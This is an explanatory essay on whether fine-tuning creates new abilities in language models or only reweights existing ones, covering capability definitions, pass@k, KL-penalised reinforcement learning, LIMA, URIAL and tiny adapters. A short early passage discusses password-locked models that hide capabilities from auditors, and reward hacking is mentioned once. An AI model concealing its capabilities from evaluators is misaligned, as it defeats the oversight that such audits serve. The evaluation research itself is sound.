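# Does fine-tuning create new capabilities in language models or reweight existing ones?

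## What separates reweighting a capability from creating one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and the model it produces is the base model. A base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Any such further training is called fine-tuning.

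Research on fine-tuning often studies two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, instead of example responses. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training step raises the probability of the attempts that passed. Either form can train a low-rank adapter instead of the whole network. The developer freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and trains only the thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,000, or about 0.4% as many.

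A derivative is a model made by training another model further. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used low-rank adapters to make three derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning and so was not strictly a base model. They trained one with SFT on 200 worked examples of answering questions with a search tool, and the other two with reinforcement learning.

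Suppose a government institute tests a model with public weights for its ability to help with cyberattacks, finds little, and publishes the result. A month later, other people have fine-tuned the model into hundreds of derivatives. Whether the result holds for them depends on what fine-tuning can do. If it only reweights, meaning it raises or lowers the probability of outputs the model could already produce in practice, then a thorough enough search of the original would have found whatever the derivatives can do. If fine-tuning can create capabilities, the result may no longer hold after the first training run. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about which capabilities count as new and which were already present, and much of it comes from people using different definitions.

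### Having a capability and showing it

A model's capabilities are what someone can get it to do, and its tendencies are what it does by default. A chat model that refuses every request for malware has a strong tendency to refuse, but its refusals are no evidence of whether it could write the malware.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, if the task is translating single French words into English, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary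 into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from a developer or auditor when a reasonable prompt exists but they have not found it. The paper constructs such cases using models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Elicitation means getting a model to exhibit a capability it possesses, whether by prompting, drawing many samples or training.

Language models that researchers haven't deliberately altered can also have capabilities they don't show. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and most of their remaining errors are failures of recall.

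### Three definitions and one bus

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo", which also counts as correct in the study, only 0.012. Does the model have the capability to answer?

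On Greenblatt's definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings the answer out. The definition is natural, but it is hard to use it to show that a model lacks a capability, since there might always be a better prompt that nobody has tried. It is also unclear which prompts count as reasonable. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open instruction-tuned models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Where the answer had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The first token isn't the full answer, but it carries information about it (a first token can be a whole word), so careful people could disagree about whether a prompt that includes it is reasonable.

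Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, look inside the network instead. They divide an input into a part that identifies which capability to use and a part that holds the data to process. Under their definition, a model possesses a capability over a stated set of inputs if, for every input in the set, a linear readout at some layer gives the right output. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, about the simplest function one can fit to them. The definition doesn't depend on the model's final output, so the researchers can describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over a capability that stays in place underneath. The capability is claimed only for the stated inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers. A single question is not enough to test for a capability,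 because a readout that always returned "Volvo Buses" would pass. The test needs a class of questions, such as the makers of a thousand products. Gekhman and colleagues did something close to this. Using other questions, they trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the B58 question, it ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates.

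*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within finite budgets of sampling, search and optimisation. Training that makes behaviours in the set more reliable is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. Gemma produced "Volvo" among 1,000 samples, so that correct answer is in the set at that budget, but it most likely is not at a budget of five samples.

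So the definitions roughly agree about the bus, but they disagree on other questions in the same study. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer to the candidates if the model had not produced it. For 9% of the questions (7.2% under stricter conditions), the true answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate. The models have those facts by something near Jain's definition, but lack them by Li and Liu's if the limit is 1,000 samples. Greenblatt's definition doesn't settle the question, because the study used only one wording of each question.

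Some of this disagreement arises because the classifier only has to pick the right answer from a list, which is easier than producing it. A readout in Jain's full sense would have to yield the answer from the question alone. Even allowing for that, it is hard to say what fine-tuning does in this case. If a little training connected such a fact to the model's output, so that it went from never giving the answer to usually giving it, Li and Liu would have to call that creation, since the accessible support grew. Jain and colleagues would call it an old capability that now shows, though both groups would agree on what had happened in the network. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which are the ones that matter once other people hold the weights.

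*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) takes a different approach, based on how much information training has to supply. It rightly notes that the usual measures, accuracy and loss, can improve with more data whether training elicits a capability or teaches one, so a learning curve can't show which happened.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

Accessible support has one practical advantage over its rivals, which is that measuring it takes only samples and a checker. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so it has to come from data. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples (n at least as large as k), count the c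 correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible handfuls of k samples that contain no correct one. Averaging over problems gives the score for a benchmark.

If one of ten samples is correct, the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the first formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.41. This method underestimates pass@k on average because the curve flattens as p grows, so guessing p too low lowers the result more than guessing it too high by the same amount raises it.

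A problem that a model rarely solves in ordinary use can score much higher on this measure when k is large. Codex, the code-writing model introduced in the paper, solves one of the paper's programming problems in only 0.5% of samples. At k = 100, the chance that at least one sample is correct rises to 39%.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so comparing two models at a single temperature may favor either one. Lucky guesses also count as successes. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1,000 of 63%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore proposes checking a random subset of the base model's successful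 attempts for valid reasoning.

For models that use tools, Zhai and colleagues define the budget by both the number of attempts and T, the number of rounds of interaction within each attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to search for the director and then for the director's nationality. A model limited to one search per attempt can't find the nationality, however many attempts it gets, unless it guesses or relies on a memorised answer.

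### The arithmetic of reweighting

"Reweighting" also has a precise meaning, which comes from the objective used in much reinforcement learning on language models. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe this objective in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* as maximizing reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep the model's language from degrading and to limit reward hacking.

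Fix a prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. The training tries to maximise

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p₀(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β is the price per unit of it. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, one introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, differentiates with respect to each q(y), and sets the result to zero:

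R(y) − β [ log( q(y) / p₀(y) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) times a constant, and the constant only makes the total come to 1. So

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( R(y)/β )

The objective is concave in q, so this is its maximum. Li and Liu give the same derivation with energy in place of reward. The optimum multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep their old probability ratio, whether both are correct or both are wrong. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret this as an update on evidence, with p₀ as the prior.

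If β = 0.2 and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the factor for correct responses is e⁵, or about 148. If the model starts out correct 2% of the time, the weights become 0.02 × e⁵ ≈ 2.97 for correct and 0.98 for wrong, and the new success rate is 2.97/3.95, or about 75%. If it starts out correct one time in a million, the same factor raises its success rate to about 0.015%.

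The reason is the KL penalty. Moving from 2% to 75% takes a KL divergence of about 2.4, which at this β gives a penalty of 0.48, less than the 0.73 of extra reward. Moving from one in a million to 75% takes a divergence of 9.8 and gives a penalty of 1.96, which is more than any possible gain in reward.

That is all for one value of β, however, and β is the developer's choice.

| Correct at the start | Chance of a success in 100 samples | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.05 |
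|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| one in a million | 0.01% | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| one in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.000015% | 33% |

In practice, β can be much smaller than either value. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with β = 0.005 and lowers it to zero. With a reward of 1, the starting value would give a factor of e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits, though this is only a rough guide because recipes scale the reward and the penalty differently. With a factor that large, the formula sets practically no limit, and training is limited instead by whether the model ever samples a correct attempt to learn from.

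An experiment by Clay and colleagues shows the difference. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation, word for word. Qwen2-7B went from producing it 3.5% of the time to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.3% to 0.7%. Models that never produced it in 10,000 samples before training never produced it afterwards either. If the formula with a single β described these runs, the odds of the quotation would have risen by the same factor each time. Instead, they rose more than 20,000-fold in the first case, 23-fold in the second and about twofold in the third. Some of the spread may come from differences between the models. But the formula gives the end point of a successful optimisation, and a run of limited length that hardly ever samples the quotation does not reach it.

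SFT fits the formula only indirectly. Li and Liu derive the reward that would make the distribution of example responses, p_demo, the optimum, and it is β · log( p_demo(y) / p₀(y) ). This reward is well behaved as long as the demonstrations resemble responses the model might have produced. It grows without limit as p₀(y) goes to zero, and they argue that SFT can then no longer be described as reweighting. Because SFT can still be run on such demonstrations, Li and Liu reject the common shorthand that SFT elicits capabilities and reinforcement learning discovers them. Imitating a stronger model's solutions may introduce something that the learner's own samples would never have contained, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the model can already produce.

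### Why the budget has to be stated

A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. The base model therefore gives some probability to every string that fits in its output, including a correct solution to any problem whose solution is short enough. (Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, but whoever draws the samples chooses those settings.) If support means "probability above zero", fine-tuning never creates a capability and a bad base model contains as many as a good one, so this definition is no use for testing models.

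Several groups therefore insist on finite budgets, though they use different terms. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses "empirical support", and Qu uses "effective support". *The Coverage Principle* (2025) provides a theory in which coverage, the probability mass that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, is necessary and sufficient for success both in post-training and in sampling many responses and keeping the best.

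Li and Liu sort the possibilities into four regimes.

- Demonstration-covered elicitation: the model already produces the behaviour stably under ordinary sampling, and training makes it the habit. Much instruction following and formatting is probably of this kind.
- Tail reweighting: the behaviour is rare at one attempt but turns up among many. A benchmark score can leap here without the model reaching anything it could not reach before, as with the 2% that became 75%.
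- Barrier-crossing discovery: success depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, and ordinary sampling does not get through.
- Unsupported: neither the demonstrations nor the model's own attempts ever touch the behaviour, so there is nothing to imitate and nothing to reward.

The difference between a tail and a barrier is whether partial progress can be kept. Without that distinction, the border can look arbitrary, because a chain of unlikely steps is just a very unlikely response. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right one time in twenty. It will get all five right together about once in 3.2 million attempts. If a checker saves each correct step before the model moves on, the model needs only about a hundred tries at individual steps. Search, tools and rewards for intermediate steps can all preserve progress this way, and Li and Liu attribute any new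 capabilities to them rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

Clay and colleagues tested partial credit on a single AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved it 3.9% of the time. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10%, and training with partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. They present this as teaching behaviour with almost no support in the original model. That seems too strong, because 3.9% is about five successes in 128 samples, so the original model could already find the solution with modest sampling. A version they had first trained down to 0% stayed at 0% under both rewards, although it learned some of the intermediate steps with partial credit.

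A small sampling budget can also make an existing capability look new. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve with any number of attempts, but they test for it with 64. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing all 64. If it does, and training then raises its success rate to 75%, the capability will appear to be new. Qu found a real case in a small Gemma model that had learned two string operations separately. It solved none of 150 held-out problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each, yet after reinforcement learning it solved 48% of them on the first attempt. The explanation was in the training logs: before training, the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. The strength of a claim that training created a capability therefore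 depends on how many attempts the starting model was given.

### Training without the penalty

The formula for q(y) assumes a KL penalty, which many recipes omit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the dominant RLVR algorithm, GRPO, as optimising exactly the penalised objective. But *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, removes the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and *UloRL* (2025) does the same. However, in ReToolSQL's comparison, lowering the penalty weight β to zero in stages gave about two percentage points higher accuracy than using no penalty.

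When β is exactly zero, the formula is undefined, and any distribution that puts all its weight on correct responses is optimal. The base model still influences which of these distributions training reaches, because it affects what gets sampled. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that without the penalty, the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. With a vanishingly small penalty, by contrast, the formula keeps all the correct responses in their original proportions. Dropping the penalty can therefore leave the model with fewer ways to reach a correct answer, even though it removes the formal constraint tying it to the base model.

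Measurements on single tokens suggest that models trained this way stay fairly close to their base models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the positions where a DAPO-trained model and its base model differ most. About 95% of the trained model's preferred tokens there had a probability of at least 0.01 under the base model. But probabilities multiply along a response. If an answer contains ten tokens that each had a 5% probability under the base model, the base model would write that answer about once in ten trillion attempts. A count of tokens also cannot show whether the base model had a likelier way to reach the same result.

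## How little does it take to adapt a pretrained model?

If very little further training turns a base model into a good assistant, pretraining must have supplied most of what the assistant can do. Much of the case for the reweighting view rests on this reasoning. Researchers have reduced the adaptation needed from a thousand examples to a page of prompt and, recently, to a handful of parameters. Their results are good evidence about where capabilities come from. They are much weaker evidence that a small adaptation brings out everything that any model derived from the base model could do, which people who test base models would also like to establish.

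### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its first well-known test. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining. Alignment, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, then teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

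"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, while the responses kept the tone of a helpful assistant.

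Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with products available in April 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also matched or beat DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65% of cases. More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave it stayed flat. But adding just 30 dialogues to LIMA's training set, probably too few to teach a model to converse, raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45% to 76%.

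This is a good argument about tone, format and the habit of answering. But the test prompts asked for things like a shakshuka recipe, a stand-up routine about a utility company, or advice on helping a six-year-old make friends. Answers to such prompts vary in quality, but they seldom contain an error that a crowd worker would catch. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about mathematics or programming, where an answer can be fluent, well organised and false. A plateau in helpfulness grades is also no evidence of a plateau in anything else.

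### A prompt and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) adapted base models without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with carefully styled answers, and the base model continues the text. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on aspects such as clarity, depth and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, a little below the 4.47 of Meta's own chat version. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version.

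In one respect, URIAL is stronger evidence than LIMA. It changed no weights, so the base model already had every ability it showed. The three examples in the prompt also didn't contain the answers to the test questions, which makes URIAL a "reasonable" prompt in the sense of Greenblatt and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. They had the chat version write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the text before it. The base model ranked the chat version's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot". These percentages don't establish that the base model could write similar answers alone, because at every position it starts from text that the chat version wrote. In a maths solution, a single differing token may also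 be the digit that decides the answer. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

### What the preference scores missed

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using LIMA's own comparison prompt, it preferred the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24% of the time. The judge rewarded a chatty style and overlooked the arithmetic. This doesn't overturn the LIMA result for recipes and advice, but it shows that a preference score can be a poor measure of reasoning.

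They then varied the number of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or whatever the dataset held, on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of lookup. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the fit gives a = 19.5 and b = 7.66, so ten times the data multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The fitted accuracy is 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with the full 7,500. Mistral-7B's accuracy grew faster, by a factor of 1.59 for each tenfold increase in data. On coding, Llama-3-8B's factor was only 1.10, though the weaker Llama-2-7B's was 1.38. The formula applies only to the range of data tested, since for Llama-3-8B on mathematics it passes 100% at about 280,000 examples.

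They had GPT-4o label the mistakes to see what the extra examples were improving. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. On mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated slightly more closely with reasoning mistakes (r² = 0.98) than with formatting mistakes (r² = 0.93). Each r² appears to be based on only four models, so the difference means little. The continued fall in reasoning mistakes is better evidence of what the extra examples improved.

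So a small set of examples does not saturate performance on reasoning tasks, and that part of the original claim is wrong. But these results don't show whether the later examples taught the model anything new, because Raghavendra and colleagues scored single answers, not pass@k. A model that climbs from 36% to 62% may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become reliable on problems it previously got right one time in four.

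Their last experiment used 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's knowledge cutoff. They compared the base model with a copy they had first fine-tuned on multi-step questions that contained no newer facts. Before either model had seen the events, the copy answered 27% of the two-step questions about them correctly and the base model 12%. With the relevant event in the prompt, the scores were 71% and 34%. When they instead trained both models on the events, the scores were 55% and 37%. They concluded that post-training helps a model learn and integrate new knowledge. But training on the events improved the two models by similar amounts, 28 points for the copy and 25 for the base model. The copy's advantage was in using a fact given in the prompt, which raised its score by 44 points and the base model's by 22.

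In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance inside the network. They trained only the final matrix of a base model, which converts the last hidden state into a score for each possible token, to imitate the token probabilities of the chat version. The earlier layers, which relate the words of a problem to each other, kept their pretrained weights. The modified Llama-2 models scored exactly as well as the chat versions on tests of toxic and harmful output, but not on the math benchmark GSM8K.

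| GSM8K accuracy | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| New output matrix only | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Official chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% |

One of their examples shows where the rest of the gap comes from. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the base model added up three unit prices and ignored the quantities. The patched model laid out the problem in steps, as the chat version did, and got the three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694. Changing the output matrix was enough to make the model lay out the steps, which accounted for about half of the gain from chat training, but adding correctly also required changes in earlier layers. This rules out the final layer as the location of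 the missing skill, but leaves open how much the earlier layers would have to change.

### The length of the shortest program

By this point the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Some researchers counted examples and others counted tokens or layers, and "knowledge" and "superficial" had no agreed meaning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed the bit as a common unit.

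They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

To solve 90% of grade-school maths problems, a program written from nothing would need to contain everything required to read English, plan the steps and calculate. Presumably it would be enormous. Now let the program read the weights θ of a language model without paying for their length:

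C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program can reach a high score if it has access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set thresholds for "short" or "high", but plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

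No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. This length includes the Python script and any data it carries, but not standard software libraries. The programs are built in three ways.

- From data: the program holds a few compressed training examples, unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model does the compressing. A text to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so examples that hardly surprise the model cost very little.
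- From parameters: the program holds the finished weights of a low-rank adapter. The data that went into training the adapter don't count.
- From prompts: the program holds a compressed prompt, as in URIAL, and leaves the weights alone.

LIMA, adapters and URIAL can all be compared by program length. In the experiments, prompts usually gave the shortest programs and modest gains, small sets of training examples did best at middle lengths, and adapters did best at the longest lengths.

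The programs can be very short. With an almost empty program, the three pretrained models (SmolLM3-3B, OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B) scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Even this length overstates what had to be added, because the Python script takes up 2,832 to 3,704 bits, depending on the method, and the examples or prompt take up less than 200 bytes. Raising the score further to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long, or roughly 150 kilobytes, and even longer programs improved it little.

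200 bytes is too little to hold grade-school arithmetic and English comprehension, so the pretrained weights must have supplied nearly all of both. A control experiment supports this. The best GSM8K score that any of the methods reached was 1.1% when starting from a randomly initialised OLMo3-7B, compared with 67.6% when starting from the pretrained model.

The new definition also answers the earlier objections. Raghavendra's curves are now what one would expect, since a moderate score takes a short program and a high score a longer one, which is why the definition includes δ. On the output matrix, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason why "superficial" should mean "reachable by a linear change at the end". When they retrained only that layer in OLMo3-7B, the programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. But the new hypothesis is better supported because it is weaker.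 Zhou and colleagues held that later training selects a format, whereas the new version allows it to improve a model's reasoning by any amount, provided the program is short.

The claim is also about information and sets no limit on computation. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from little more than the rules and a procedure for playing against itself. Its training program is short, but neither the program nor the initial random weights contained the skill. Similarly, a short program could run a month of reinforcement learning on a language model and give it an ability that it did not have before in any practical sense. The programs in this study were far more modest, so their results do favour elicitation, though a program's shortness alone would not be evidence for it.

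### Thirteen numbers

Adapters can get much smaller than the ones in that study. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a version, TinyLoRA, that can have as few as one. It first splits each weight matrix W into its singular value decomposition and keeps only the strongest directions, UΣVᵀ. The update is then

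W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

The matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the layers can share. When they do, changing one number shifts each layer's weights in a direction fixed in advance.

Reinforcement learning on just 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. With 120 numbers, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning at the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn more irrelevant detail. In reinforcement learning, marking four attempts right or wrong supplies at most four bits per problem, all of them relevant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to imitate a written solution of hundreds of tokens, including its incidental wording. Training on solutions in the model's own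 words might narrow the gap, since the model would have less wording to learn.

An update this small cannot have memorised its training set, and one can put a number on that. Thirteen 16-bit numbers allow 2^208 different adapters. For m randomly drawn problems, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that no adapter's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those problems by more than

√( (208 · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m )

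provided each adapter gives a fixed answer to each problem. With GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, this comes to about 0.10, or ten percentage points. For an update to all 7.6 billion parameters it comes to more than 2,000, which is no guarantee at all. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees in the same spirit.

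Much of the 15-point gain may reflect the kind of improvement that a different set-up can produce without training, rather than better reasoning. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used the prompts and settings of another project, SimpleRL, which reports 88.2% on GSM8K for the same untuned model, 12 points higher than in the first experiments. The version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%. Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Averaged over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and 53.2% with 196, while training the whole network gave 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers, but they tested only mathematics.

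Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) went further in *How Low Can You Go* and dropped the gradients. Because they had at most four numbers to set, they could try a setting, count how many problems the model solved, and use a statistical model to choose the next setting. Across ten models from four families, this search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning on the same adapters, so training for mathematics at this scale amounts to finding good values for at most four numbers.

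Less extreme results are common. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters did about as well as updating all the weights, even at the lowest ranks. In *Tina* (2025), Wang, Asilis and colleagues used reinforcement learning with low-rank adapters to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, for about $9. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Akgül, Kannan and colleagues tested how small an adapter could reproduce a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Adapters with under 0.5% of the parameters, trained on the reinforcement-trained model's token probabilities for 100 problems, matched its accuracy on two maths benchmarks.

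Akgül and colleagues also report that swapping in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at 1% to 4% of positions, recovered its accuracy exactly. If one always picks the top token, replacing every disagreement reproduces the trained model's output, so the accuracy had to match. The adapter result is more informative because such a small change was not guaranteed to be enough.

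### Does cheap adaptation find the limit?

A tester who tries a few hundred short programs on a base model can't treat the best score as the capability ceiling for models derived from it. The curves of Vergara-Browne and colleagues flatten out, but they don't establish a ceiling either, because every point on them is the best result that one team found with a few methods. A shorter program might reach the same score, and a program of the same length might score higher.

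In their own data, adapting the pretrained SmolLM3 fell well short of full post-training. Its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, while the version that had been through its developers' full post-training reached 82.8%. The gap remained even though the adaptation took about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits and used an extended version of GSM8K's training set, with 395,000 examples. That many bits is the size of the whole 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, so the score almost certainly came from fine-tuning every weight. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the two models scored 49.6% and 70.5%.

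Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that the developers' post-training data included training data for both benchmarks. This matters a good deal for their finding that post-trained models need only a very short program to do well, but it matters less here, because the 58.4% also came from training on GSM8K material. A bigger complication is that their "pretrained" checkpoint appears to be the one from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3's developers then trained it on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began. Few people who fine-tune a public model could afford that, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate of what an outsider could add. It does show that a thorough attempt to adapt a checkpoint, using the right kind of data and updating every weight, can fall far short of what later training achieves with the same checkpoint.

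Lighter fine-tuning can underestimate a model's ability by more. Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the LIMA examples, but 46.5% after fine-tuning on the same number of maths examples. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and in general needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Both families performed similarly after full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Whatever the cause, a failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a slightly larger one would also fail.

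A short adapter can also be hard to find, just as a short password to an encrypted archive can be hard to guess. The adapter's length doesn't reflect the thousands of graded attempts used to choose its values, and for a task without an automatic checker, nobody may know how to choose them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to judge whether releasing a model's weights is safe, because releasing a model that contains little information about a dangerous task doesn't make the task easier. In practice, finding a short program proves that the model is easy to adapt to the task, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is hard to adapt, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program.

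## What changes inside a network when it is fine-tuned?

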